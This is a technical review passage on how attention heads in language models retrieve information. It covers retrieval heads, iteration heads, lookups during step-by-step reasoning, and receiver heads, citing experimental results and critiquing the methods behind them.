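Part of the difference in Llama 3 comes from its design, in which four heads share each set of stored keys and values, so all four must keep the full text if one needs it. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) found 47 retrieval heads in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, with an average of 1.5 in each group that had any. That makes about 31 of 256 groups, or 12%, well short of 50%. Heads in Llama-2-7B don't share keys and values, so sharing can't explain its 25%. The 25% and 50% are budgets that the researchers chose, so they show that this many heads were enough, but the models may need fewer.

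### The active heads change from token to token

All these definitions produce a fixed list of heads for each model. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead applied the copying rule separately to every token the model wrote. Its needles were random identifiers, which the models could not have seen in training.

In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads met the rule at each step, with a standard deviation of 7.7. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 238 met it at least once. The Jaccard index, which is the number of heads that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged 0.28 between consecutive tokens. If both tokens had 13 active heads, about six would carry over and seven would be replaced. Four other models had averages between 0.32 and 0.51.

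This is compatible with an earlier result from Wu and colleagues, who found 12 heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B that were active in every test. They counted a head as active if it copied at least one token of the needle, so a head could count as active in every test and still be inactive for most tokens.

The active heads change from token to token, but figures from Lin and colleagues suggest that they mostly stay within a pool of about a tenth of the model's heads. Lin and colleagues argue instead that even a long fixed list leaves out most of the active heads, because the Jaccard index between the active heads and the list was 0.35 for the top 20 heads and 0.124 for the top 100. But the difference in size between the two sets limits the index. With 13 active heads on average, it could not have exceeded 13/20, or 0.65, for the top 20, and 0.35 corresponds to eight or nine of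 the 13 being on the list. For the top 100, the maximum is 13/100, or 0.13, so the list must have contained nearly all the active heads.

The researchers then ran each step twice. The first run identified the active heads, and the second repeated the step with those heads ablated. Ablating the active heads hurt retrieval far more than ablating the same average number of heads from the fixed list or at random. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero as the researchers increased the number of active heads ablated to 20. Other heads, including several from the fixed top 20, began to meet the copying rule, but they didn't restore the correct answer.

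The comparison favours the active heads because they were already known to be attending to the right token, whereas some heads on a fixed list are idle at any given step. A more practical test used five heads to choose which parts of a text a model could read when answering questions that combine two facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing new heads at each step gave an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 55.9, compared with 51.0 for a fixed set of five. In Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads did better, 53.9 to 49.9, and in three other models the gap was less than two points.

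Lin and colleagues also found that the model's final vector at one token predicts which heads will be active at the next, with a leading correlation of 0.93. They suggest that the model plans its retrieval. A simpler explanation is that a model partway through copying a long identifier will probably still be copying it one token later.

### Rotary encoding and retrieval heads

A retrieval head has to match a query with a key thousands of tokens away, even though rotary encoding rotates the two by different amounts. Model designers often slow the rotation by raising a setting called the base. Bayram compared four models of similar size to test whether a higher base prevents retrieval heads from forming. The test measured how often a head's strongest attention fell on the needle at the point where the answer begins, with a threshold of 0.1.

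| Model | Rotary base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

The number of retrieval heads doesn't fall as the base rises. OLMo has nearly twice as many as Llama-3.1 with the same base, so other differences between the models, such as their training data, must also affect the number. Because the four models differ in so many ways, we can't isolate the effect of the base by comparing them.

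Ablating all 87 retrieval heads in OLMo cut accuracy on the needle test from 100% to zero, and ablating 58 in Qwen cut it to 58%. Ablating the same number of random heads had no effect in either model.

Bayram then zeroed only some of the 128 dimensions in each of OLMo's 30 strongest retrieval heads at once. Zeroing the 16 slowest-turning dimensions reduced accuracy to 88.5%, and zeroing the 32 slowest reduced it to 17.5%. Accuracy was still 98% with 32 random dimensions zeroed. Zeroing the 16 fastest had no effect, and neither did zeroing the 16 slowest in other heads in the same layers. This supports Barbero and colleagues' suspicion that the slow dimensions carry meaning.

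The same change had a larger but less specific effect in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the 16 slowest dimensions cut accuracy to 31%, but it also raised perplexity on ordinary text by 10%, compared with 0.9% in OLMo.

Setting a dimension to zero removes its content as well as its rotation, so these results don't show that retrieval needs the rotation. *HeadMem* suggests that some heads can retrieve without it. It compared queries and keys from before the rotation in 16 heads of Llama-3.1-8B to select 2,048 tokens from 128,000-token texts. The selected tokens included the answer to 80.9% of questions, compared with 69.3% for BM25, a standard keyword search. But *HeadMem* also chose its heads without the rotation, and other retrieval heads may depend on it.

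In Bayram's experiments on Mistral-7B, removing slow dimensions from the top 31% of retrieval heads lowered accuracy by only half a point, while removing them from all retrieval heads lowered it by 69 points. In the first case, the untouched heads had apparently compensated for the damaged ones, so an experiment that alters only some of the heads can easily miss the effect.

The choice of detector mattered just as much. Of the heads selected by either Bayram's quick test or a stricter copying score, only 22% in Qwen and 47% in OLMo were selected by both. In one Mistral experiment, removing slow dimensions from half of the heads chosen by the quick test lowered accuracy by 20.5 points, but the same change in supposedly unrelated heads lowered it to 58.5%. With heads chosen by the stricter score, accuracy fell to zero, and changing the control heads had no effect. The quick test had probably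 left retrieval heads in the control group.

Retrieval heads may also develop much later in training than induction heads, which formed within about 5 billion tokens in Olsson and colleagues' models. Across 45 training checkpoints of OLMo-2, Bayram counted about 100 retrieval heads until roughly 2 trillion tokens, after which the count rose sharply to between 300 and 449. The finished model had only 87 in the main comparison, so the size of this rise is uncertain.

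### What the heads match

*HeadMem* scores heads much as QRHead does, by the attention from a question's tokens to the answer, but the model processes the text and the question separately. Similarly, a head late in a reasoning trace has to use keys that the model computed before they were needed.

The top 16 heads in Llama-3.1-8B behave much like induction heads. Their average induction score was 0.195, against 0.023 for the other heads, and the rank correlation between the induction score and the retrieval measure across all 1,024 heads was 0.70. But the three induction heads that Olsson and colleagues examined scored between 0.75 and 0.94, so even allowing for the different test sequences, some of the 16 are probably weak induction heads or not induction heads at all.

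The overlap also depends on the model. The correlation was 0.45 in Mistral-7B and 0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's retrieval heads had lower induction scores than its other heads (0.009 against 0.039). They attended to the earlier copy of the current token, with an average weight of 0.153, against 0.018 for other heads. A retrieval head is often also an induction head in Llama, while the two are largely separate in Qwen. In both models, the retrieval heads look up the question's words in the text.

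The models rely on these heads when they read a text normally. Ablating the 16 heads in Llama reduced its average score on a set of long-context tasks from 82.5 to 54.4. Ablating 23 random sets of heads from the same layers gave a median score of 79.3, but three of those sets lowered the score at least as much as the retrieval heads did. The five most harmful random sets all contained one of two heads from a single layer, and ablating one of those two alone lowered the score by 16.9 points. *HeadMem* ranked neither head in its top 16, so a head can be essential to a long-context task without giving much attention to the answer.

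### Evidence that doesn't match

Suppose a long text contains "A = 12345", then much later "B = A" and "C = B", and the question asks which variables equal 12345. Searching for 12345 finds only the first statement. The answer also depends on the other two, but they contain nothing from the question.

*HeadMem* tested chains of five such statements. Its 2,048 selected tokens never included all five. On texts of 128,000 tokens, Llama scored 35.8 and Qwen2.5 scored 23.0. Adding the missing statements without lengthening the selection raised the scores to 98.8 and 92.2. Both models could follow the chain once they had all the statements, and they scored higher than when they read the entire text (60.8 and 39.5).

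The same problem was smaller for questions that combine facts from two paragraphs. The selection contained both paragraphs in full for at most 18.8% of these questions. Adding both paragraphs at 128,000 tokens raised Llama's score from 48.8 to 63.8 and Qwen's from 37.5 to 60.0.

The heads can match words by meaning as well as identical words. On NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the question and the needle are linked only by meaning, *HeadMem* scored 34.8 at 8,000 tokens, compared with 9.0 for keyword search, but its score fell to 5.5 at 128,000 tokens. Heads above the first layers can match by meaning because they read vectors that already reflect a word's associations. These associations cover links that hold in almost any text, such as the one between "Eiffel Tower" and "France", but not the link between "C = B" and 12345, which has to be worked out by following the chain.

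A retrieval head's attention is therefore good evidence that two parts of a text match, but a reasoning step can depend on earlier text that doesn't match it. For example, a trace might assume early on that two events are independent and later multiply their probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4. Retrieval heads may well attend to the places where the model worked out those two numbers. But the multiplication is valid only because of the independence assumption, which shares no numbers with it and perhaps no words. Changing the assumption could change the answer, so the assumption is functionally important even if no retrieval head attends to it.

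Writing out the reasoning can supply the missing match. Once the model has written "B = 12345" in its trace, a retrieval head can use the letter B to find "C = B".

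## How heads look up information during step-by-step reasoning

Each step a model writes can give its heads something new to look up, as "B = 12345" does in the chain of variables. A long solution may need dozens of such lookups, each starting from the result of the previous one. Researchers have mostly studied these lookups in tasks with a fixed order of steps, where they know in advance which token the model needs at each step.

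### Iteration heads

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained small transformers to update a running value one input at a time. One task was parity, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The running value, or state, starts at 0, and each step combines it with the next input:

$$s_t=F(s_{t-1},x_t)$$

For parity, $F$ returns 0 if the two values are equal and 1 if they differ. The model reads all $L$ inputs and an end-of-input marker, then writes every state in turn. To write $s_t$, it needs the previous state, which it has just written, and the input $x_t$, which is $L$ tokens back. Because $L$ varies from string to string, a head that always attends the same distance back would not find $x_t$ in every string.

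The models solved this with two heads, one in each layer, in an arrangement that Cabannes and colleagues call an iteration head. Suppose a string has 29 inputs, so the marker is at position 30, and the model is at position 34, about to write the fifth state:

1. The head in the first layer attends to the marker and copies its position, 30.
2. The first feed-forward network works out which input comes next: 34 − 30 + 1 = 5.
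3. The head in the second layer attends to position 5 and copies $x_5$.
4. The second feed-forward network combines $x_5$ with the current token, $s_4$, to produce $s_5$.

Blocking either head's attention to its target reduced accuracy to near chance. Blocking everything except those targets left accuracy perfect.

For strings of a given length, the attention maps hardly changed with the inputs. The first head attends to the same marker at every step, which produces the same vertical stripe as an attention sink, yet the model fails without it. The second head's attention depends only on the step number, but the value it copies depends on the input. A head's attention pattern can therefore be independent of content even when the head carries content the model needs.

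The heads look up the information, and the second feed-forward network applies most of the update rule. When Cabannes and colleagues took a model trained to copy strings and retrained only that network on parity, the model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. The two-head circuit isn't the only solution. Models with small token vectors sometimes attended to every other input, and a model with a single layer also learned to write correct parity traces.

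*Opening the Black Box* describes iteration heads as attending to the model's own earlier tokens to carry interim results forward. In this circuit, the interim result is the current token, so no head is needed to retrieve it. In an ordinary reasoning trace, the result may be hundreds of tokens back, in which case a head must retrieve it.

### Heads shared between steps

In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied the pretrained model Llama-2 7B on logic puzzles about invented creatures. In one puzzle, the model reads "Tumpuses are bright. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus" and must determine whether Max is bright. It first infers that Max is a tumpus, then that Max is bright. The invented words prevent it from relying on facts learned in training.

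The researchers split each solution into ten subtasks, in which the model chose a statement, copied it, or combined two statements into a new one. The sets of heads used for different kinds of subtask overlapped heavily, although the researchers had expected each kind to have its own. The heads they had selected for combining statements worked for all ten subtasks. With about 400 of the model's 1,024 heads left active and the outputs of the others replaced by their averages, the model kept more than 90% of its original accuracy. This result doesn't show that all 400 heads were necessary.

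Dutta and colleagues looked for where answers came from by starting with the heads that wrote the answer token and tracing back through the positions that heads read. Some routes led to the question, some to the model's own earlier sentences, and some to worked examples in the prompt. The examples were the wrong place to look, because the same invented word had a different role in them. Steps that combined statements drew on the model's own text, while copying steps drew mainly on the question. This tracing identifies the available routes, but not how much the answer depends on each.

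Ordinary word problems also seem to involve many heads at once. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) ran a small Qwen model on arithmetic problems with and without written reasoning. They patched head outputs from the run with reasoning into the run without it, at the point where the answer was due. Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect, but patching a set of heads together moved the output towards that of the reasoning run. Patching in outputs from a different problem also had some effect, so part of what these heads carry isn't specific to the problem.

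*Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) sorts heads in Qwen3-8B by the shape of their attention maps on logic problems with labelled rules. Its "aggregation heads" spread a newly derived statement, such as "Gary is round", to many later tokens, which appears as a vertical stripe in the map. An attention sink makes the same stripe, so the shape alone doesn't show that later steps use the statement.

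### Broad and targeted retrieval

Shan and colleagues give the most detailed account of repeated lookups in pretrained models. The records in their counting task are statements such as "Seoul received a score of 86", scattered through essays by Paul Graham. The models can answer directly or list the records in a reasoning trace first.

When models answered directly about 1,000-token passages, median accuracy across 12 groups of models fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Reasoning raised average accuracy across all record counts and passage lengths up to 20,000 tokens by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

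The two modes use attention differently. In broad retrieval, a head attends to many records at once, just before the model gives its answer. The researchers score this as

$$B_h=M_h\cdot\frac{n_h}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of records, $M_h$ is the total attention that head $h$ gives them, and $n_h$ is the effective number of records it attends to. If $p_j$ is the share of that total going to record $j$, then

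$$n_h=\exp\Big(-\sum_{j}p_j\log p_j\Big)$$

If a head puts 0.15 of its attention on each of four records, $n_h$ is 4 and the score is 0.60 × 4/4 = 0.60. If it puts the whole 0.60 on one record, $n_h$ is 1 and the score falls to 0.60 × 1/4 = 0.15.

In targeted retrieval, a head attends to the one record that the model is about to list. The score is the attention this record receives from the token just before the list item:

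$$T_h=\sum_{s\in S_k}A_h(q_k,s)$$

where $S_k$ contains the tokens of record $k$ and $A_h(q_k,s)$ is the attention weight from position $q_k$, just before the item, to token $s$. For the two heads in the example, the scores are reversed. The head that concentrates on the next record scores 0.60, and the one that spreads its attention scores 0.15.

The researchers then ablated the heads with high targeted scores at the last item of the list and throughout the rest of the trace. The table shows how much failures increased, in percentage points.

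| Model | Heads ablated | Wrong next item | Wrong final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 128 targeted heads | 60 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random heads, same layers | 10 | 36.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 6 targeted heads | 80 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Random heads, same layers | 6.7 | 56.7 |

The effect on the next item is better evidence for a lookup than the effect on the final count, because ablating random heads also damaged the final count considerably. This is probably because the ablation continued through everything the model wrote afterwards. Each figure comes from only ten traces, but the difference between ablating targeted and random heads is large in both models.

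The number of heads involved differs greatly between Gemma and Qwen. In Gemma, ablating a single head reduced the share of correct next items from eight in ten to one in ten. In Qwen, at least nine in ten were still correct with 64 heads ablated, and the share fell to four in ten only with 128 ablated. Researchers who stopped at 64 could have concluded that these heads don't matter for the next lookup. When Shan and colleagues ablated smaller groups in Qwen, some heads in later layers attended more to the next record. These later heads may have compensated for the ablated ones, but the researchers didn't test this.

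Small models can learn targeted retrieval from ordinary next-token training. Two four-layer transformers were trained to count characters, one on text that included lists of matches and one on text without them. The model trained with lists reached 95% accuracy and developed targeted heads, while the other reached 21% and developed broad ones. Ablating the eight strongest targeted heads reduced the share of correct next items to 68.2%, compared with 77.3% when control heads were ablated. This gap is much smaller than in the pretrained models.

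### Keeping track of progress

To find the next record, a model also has to track which records it has already listed. Shan and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly retrieves a record and updates an internal state, then reads the total from the trace. They call the vectors at a list item a counter state if those vectors encode how many items the model has listed.

A simple classifier recovered the item number from these vectors 98% of the time in selected Qwen traces that were correct and numbered, though the written numbers might explain that result. Across a wider range of traces, its accuracy was 58.9% in Qwen and 71.8% in Gemma, compared with 10% for guessing.

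The patching experiment therefore used lists without numbers. The researchers took the vectors from item 4, for example, and patched them into item 3 at one layer. If these vectors encode progress through the list, the model should skip record 4 and list record 5 next. In 30 trials per model, Qwen made the predicted jump 24 times and Gemma 21 times. When the researchers patched in an item's own vectors instead, Qwen never made the jump and Gemma made it twice. After a successful jump, the next item was also correct without another patch in all 24 cases for Qwen and 20 of 21 for Gemma.

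These results show that the vectors guide the next lookup, but they needn't contain a count. The patch covered the whole item, including the city and its score, so a model could instead use that content to find the record it listed last and move to the next one. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their patches transfer both kinds of information. Patching only the last token or the last four tokens worked less well.

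Patching in the other direction made Qwen repeat a record in 29 of 30 trials and Gemma in 22 of 30. Gemma then continued correctly in 18 of those 22 trials, but Qwen did so in only 5 of its 29, so the patched vectors don't fully control what follows. Repeating a record might lead Qwen to recheck or restart its list, but the researchers haven't tested this.

The models relied on the trace for the final total. Zeroing the vectors at the original records, with the trace in place, left accuracy at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma. Zeroing the trace instead reduced accuracy to 1% and 15%. Many of these traces were numbered, so the last number already gave the answer. The original records mattered more when the models wrote unnumbered lists with their reasoning mode turned off. Zeroing the records then reduced accuracy from 100% to 91% in Qwen and from 79% to 62% in Gemma, while zeroing the list reduced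 it to 12% and 30%.

### How lookup errors add up

Listing records one at a time makes each lookup easier, but the model has to get every one right. If each of $N$ lookups fails independently with probability $\gamma$, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$(1-\gamma)^N$$

If each step fails 2% of the time, 20 steps all succeed about 67% of the time ($0.98^{20}$), and 100 steps all succeed 13% of the time. To get 20 steps right 95% of the time, the failure rate has to be about 0.26% per step.

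Shan and colleagues fitted a version of this formula to their results, letting $\gamma$ vary with the length of the passage. For record counts left out of the fit, its predictions of median accuracy were typically off by 3.6 percentage points. But they estimated $\gamma$ from final answers, so it includes every kind of failure that grows with the record count. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the steps fail independently.

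Some failures aren't caused by compounding. With one record in a passage of 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B was right in 22 of 30 direct answers but only 14 of 30 answers after reasoning. In 12 of the 16 failures after reasoning, it reached its 4,096-token limit, usually while repeating phrases. The formula also leaves out self-correction. A model may recover from a failed lookup by checking its list, or make further mistakes by building on a wrong result.

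### When the right passage gets too little attention

The failure rate per step can rise with length even when retrieval heads still favour the right passage. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DYSCO* with a task called path traversal. The prompt lists one-way connections between cities, and the model has to write a route of four connections. Each city has only one way out, so at each step the model only has to find the line that starts with its current city.

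As the prompt grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the retrieval heads of the kind selected by attention from a question still ranked the correct connection among the top 5%. But the share of attention that connection received fell sharply, roughly in line with accuracy, because softmax dilutes attention as the number of competing tokens grows.

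Ranking in the top 5% is also a weaker result in a longer prompt. The correct connection could rank behind at most about a dozen others in the shortest prompts, which had about 250 connections, but behind as many as 99 in the longest, which had about 2,000. The heads may therefore have become worse at picking out the exact connection, as well as giving it less attention.

Ye and colleagues' method, DySCO, uses the retrieval heads to redirect the others. At each step, it averages the attention of the retrieval heads, selects the tokens that receive most of it, and adds $\log\beta$ to those tokens' scores in every head. If the selected tokens held a share $a$ of a head's attention, their new share is

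$$\frac{\beta a}{\beta a+1-a}$$

With $\beta=2$, a share of 10% becomes about 18%. The table shows the percentage of complete routes each model got right. Uniform sharpening, the comparison method, strengthens every head's existing attention pattern without selecting any tokens.

| Model and method | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 45 | 19 | 1 |
| With uniform sharpening | 59 | 46 | 25 | 2 |
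| With DySCO | 65 | 51 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 67 | 32 | 21 |
| With uniform sharpening | 82 | 68 | 40 | 19 |
| With DySCO | 79 | 71 | 46 | 33 |

For Qwen3-8B at 16,000 tokens, DySCO scored 33%, compared with 20% when random heads selected the tokens and 23% when the tokens were chosen only once, at the start. The improvement therefore depends on using the right heads and on updating the selection as the model moves along the route.

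Too little attention explains only part of the failure, because DySCO barely helped Qwen3-8B at 32,000 tokens. At that length, the method could select up to 4,096 tokens, enough for about 250 connections, and it strengthened the wrong connections as much as the right one. On LongBench v2, which uses realistic documents, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 43.4 to 51.2 at 64,000 tokens when the model reasoned first. Using random heads instead raised the score to 47.0, which is almost half of the gain, so the benefit on this benchmark is less specific to retrieval heads.

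Ye and colleagues designed DySCO for inputs much longer than the output. A long reasoning trace after a short question is the opposite case, and the model itself wrote most of the tokens that compete for attention.

### Going back over the evidence

A model can also return to the same evidence several times before it answers. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) gave models one letter per turn of a conversation and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. In a typical sequence of 40 letters, one appeared 22 times and the other 18. The models judged the same sequences both with and without reasoning first.

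The researchers estimated how much each position influenced the answer by fitting

$$y=b+\sum_{i=1}^{T}w_i x_i$$

Here $y$ is the model's final preference for one letter over the other, $b$ is a constant, and $x_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on which letter appeared at position $i$. A model that counts correctly should give every position the same weight $w_i$. Direct answers did little better than guessing and depended mostly on the last few letters. After reasoning, accuracy improved and the weights were nearly equal.

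Attention at the final answer didn't change to match. In both modes, the heads that responded most to the letters still attended mainly to the first and last of them. Judged by that attention alone, the letters in the middle would seem not to matter, although they influenced the answer about as much as the others. (The peak at the first letter may partly be an attention sink.)

The reasoning traces suggest why. In several traces that Xue and colleagues selected as examples, attention moved through the letters in order as the model counted them, and in one it went through them again when the model rechecked. At the end, the model attended partly to the counts it had written. The middle letters could therefore affect the answer through those counts, without receiving much attention at the last step.

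This evidence is descriptive because the researchers didn't change the written counts or block attention to them. They also can't rule out that the model had already formed a count while reading. Shan and colleagues did intervene in their zeroing experiments, but on a different task.

### Lookups without a known target

In all these tasks, the researchers could identify the token the model needed, and it was usually in the prompt. Calculating the targeted score requires a labelled record. Shan and colleagues also excluded the parts of traces where models reflected on their own work, because these don't follow the order of the list.

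Open-ended reasoning has no labels marking which earlier sentence a model should look up. A model solving a geometry problem may need a length that it worked out 3,000 tokens earlier, after two failed attempts that produced different values. To score whether the model found the right value in its trace, a researcher first has to decide which sentence was the right one, and may choose a different sentence from the one the model used.

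*ATTNPO* (2026) asked three language models to label each reasoning step as essential or redundant, and kept only the steps on which all three agreed. It then looked for "key-focus heads", which attend more to essential steps than to redundant ones while the model writes its final solution. Requiring agreement makes the labels more consistent but removes the difficult cases. The paper notes that a step can look redundant and still contribute to a correct solution.

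Even the total attention a model gives to its trace is hard to interpret. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that, on 15 school mathematics problems, a small DeepSeek reasoning model gave the trace an average of 29% of its attention at the final answer token. The paper also used shuffled traces to test how much this kind of attention depends on content. The gap in attention between real and shuffled traces was 7 to 19 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 7 to 15 for Qwen3-8B, and 0 to 6 for Qwen3-0.6B. The paper concludes that much of the 29% depends on position rather than meaning. That may overstate the case if the shuffled traces kept the same numbers and words, since a head that attends to a particular number could still do so after shuffling.

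## Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues have no labels showing which earlier sentence a model depends on, so they look for receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. They treat those sentences as candidates for "thought anchors", their term for steps with an outsized influence on the rest of the trace.

They published the method in June 2025 and revised the paper that October. All of their numbers below come from the June version.

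### From attention weights to a head's score

The main model is R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to reason. Bogdan and colleagues wanted problems that the model could solve only some of the time, so they ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. They chose ten problems that it solved in 25% to 75% of attempts and kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each, 20 in total.

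For one head and one trace, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Average the attention weights between every pair of sentences. If sentence $i$ has $n_i$ tokens and a later sentence $j$ has $n_j$, the entry for the pair is

$$M_{j,i}=\frac{1}{n_j\,n_i}\sum_{t\in j}\sum_{s\in i}A_{t,s}$$

2. For each sentence, average these entries over all sentences at least four places later. In a trace of $N$ sentences, this gives

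$$v_i=\frac{1}{N-i-3}\sum_{j=i+4}^{N}M_{j,i}$$

3. Compute the kurtosis of the scores $v_i$, which measures how far a few extreme values dominate their spread:

$$K=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)^2\right)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of sentences with a score and $\bar v$ is their average score. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

In the first step, for example, a later sentence of two tokens and an earlier one of three have six attention weights between them. If the weights are 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.03, the entry is their average, 0.12/6 = 0.02. The second step skips the nearest sentences, which removes most of the attention that a sentence receives only because the model has just written it.

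Each head's final score is its average kurtosis over the 20 traces. No threshold separates receiver heads from the rest. Bogdan and colleagues mostly use the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis, less than 1% of the model's 1,920, but use 32 or 64 in some analyses. A sentence's receiver-head score is its average $v_i$ across the chosen heads, and a broadcasting sentence is one with an unusually high score.

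*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper by other researchers on making it harder to train a copy of a reasoning model on its traces, labels sentences with high broadcasting scores as thought anchors.

### Evidence that receiver heads are a consistent group

Kurtosis scores from half of the problems correlated at r = 0.67 with scores from the other half. The ranking is therefore not mostly noise, and receiver heads are a fairly stable group, although the heads with the most concentrated attention vary somewhat between traces. This consistency doesn't show that the heads respond to meaning, since a head that always attended to the same kind of punctuation would be just as consistent.

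The top 16 heads also tend to attend to the same sentences. Across the sentences of a trace, the scores from two of these heads correlated at 0.60 on average. But randomly selected heads correlated at 0.45, so much of the agreement isn't specific to receiver heads. Certain sentences attract attention from heads of all kinds, possibly because of their importance, position or punctuation.

The best evidence that receiver heads attend to important sentences comes from the kinds of sentences they favor. Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort every sentence into one of eight categories. Receiver heads attended most to sentences that state a plan ("Let's try that approach to cross-verify"), express uncertainty or go back on an earlier step ("There's a discrepancy here"), or check earlier work. Sentences that do calculations received very little of this attention, even though they were the largest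 category, at 32.7% of the total.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller DeepSeek model built on Llama, showed the same ordering. The differences were less obvious, so the researchers used 64 heads instead of 16 to make them clearer. Planning, uncertainty and checking sentences each still scored significantly higher than both calculations and recalled facts. Receiver heads were more common in later layers in the Qwen model, but not in the Llama model.

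The pattern may not extend beyond mathematics. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a five-day project on legal reasoning by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, found that the sentences with the most influence under resampling centred on facts.

### What kurtosis measures

Suppose that all but one of the $n$ sentences in a trace have the same score and the remaining one scores higher. The kurtosis is then

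$$K=\frac{n^2}{n-1}-3$$

The size of the gap doesn't affect the kurtosis, which is 8.1 with 10 sentences and 98 with 100.

In a trace of 100 sentences, one head might give 99 sentences an average weight of 0.00020 each and the remaining sentence 0.00021. A second head might also give 99 sentences 0.00020 each, but give the remaining one 0.02. Both heads have a kurtosis of 98, although the second attends to its top sentence about 95 times as strongly as the first does. In real data the weights of the ordinary sentences vary too, so a high kurtosis requires an outlier that is large relative to that variation, whatever its absolute size.

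Kurtosis measures how unevenly a head distributes its attention across the sentences of the trace, not how much attention they receive in total. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the input, which belongs to the prompt, not the trace. A head could give 95% of its attention to that token, output almost nothing, and still rank among the top receiver heads because of how it distributes the other 5%.

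The measure also gives higher scores to heads that attend to very few sentences. If a head attends equally to ten sentences out of 100 and ignores the rest, its kurtosis is only 8.1, the same as if it attended to one sentence out of ten. A head that attended to ten intermediate results would therefore rank far below one that repeatedly attended to a single line break.

The highest possible value grows with the number of sentences, which makes comparisons between traces of different lengths unreliable. A model that writes longer traces could appear to have stronger receiver heads for that reason alone. The ranking within the 20 traces is fairer because every head is scored on the same text, though the longest traces can contribute the most to the average.

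### Position and sentence length

Bogdan and colleagues describe two ways in which a sentence's position affects its score, and the two work in opposite directions.

Dilution lowers the scores of late sentences. In the paper's example, sentences 21 to 29 might have only two broadcasting sentences to attend to, each receiving half of the attention. By sentence 100 there might be ten, each receiving a tenth. Late sentences miss the period when few sentences share the attention, which raises the scores of early ones.

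By a rough calculation, if a head ignored content and spread its attention evenly over a trace of 144 equally long sentences, dilution would make the first sentence score about three times as high as the hundredth. The head's kurtosis would be only about 5, though, so dilution alone can't produce a sharply peaked receiver head. It is more likely to affect which sentences appear important.

Proximity raises the scores of late sentences, because heads tend to attend more to recent text and a late sentence is close to all the sentences that follow it. In a trace of 120 sentences, the sentences after sentence 100 are at most 20 sentences away from it, while those after sentence 20 are up to 100 away. Leaving out the nearest sentences reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

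Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why dilution and proximity should cancel out. They looked for signs that either one invalidated their findings and found none, so they made no further correction. Proximity could still explain part of the result for checking sentences, which tend to come in the second half of a trace. Scores for late sentences are also noisier. The score of a sentence four places from the end depends on a single later sentence, so chance can more easily make it an outlier.

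Sentence length is a separate problem, which they don't discuss. The first step averages over tokens, so a sentence with one heavily attended token scores lower the longer it is. Suppose the last token of a 30-token calculation is the result, which receives a weight of 0.05 from later tokens, and the other tokens receive nothing. The calculation's average is 0.0017. If each of the five tokens in "Let me check that." receives 0.004, that sentence's average is 0.004. The calculation receives 2.5 times as much attention in total but scores less than half as high.

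Planning and uncertainty sentences are often short, while calculations are often long strings of digits and symbols. Averaging attention over the tokens in each sentence could therefore account for some of the difference in the attention they receive. Repeating the analysis with the total attention to each sentence, or with the attention to its most-attended token, would show how much.

### Reasoning models and their base models

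If training a model to reason teaches it to return to key steps, its receiver heads should concentrate their attention more than the base model's do. Bogdan and colleagues tested this by giving the reasoning model's traces to the base version of Qwen-14B. They found the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis in each model and ranked the sentences by their receiver-head scores. Compared with the base model, the reasoning model gave 1.8 times as much attention to the top sentences and less to low-ranking ones.

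This comparison avoids two of the problems with kurtosis, because both models processed the same text and the 1.8 refers to an amount of attention. However, the base model processed text written by another model, and the reasoning model might concentrate its attention more simply because the traces are typical of its own output. Repeating the comparison on traces written by the base model would help check this.

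The larger problem is that the result didn't replicate in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which showed no difference from its base model. The paper's introduction says that reasoning models in general narrow their attention more than base models, but its appendix calls the conclusion "somewhat tenuous". The appendix is closer to what the data support, because one positive result and one null result can't show that reasoning training produces receiver heads.

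*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning causes little or no change in attention behaviour. This makes the Llama result less surprising, but the Qwen result needs explaining.

### Could a broadcasting sentence be a sink?

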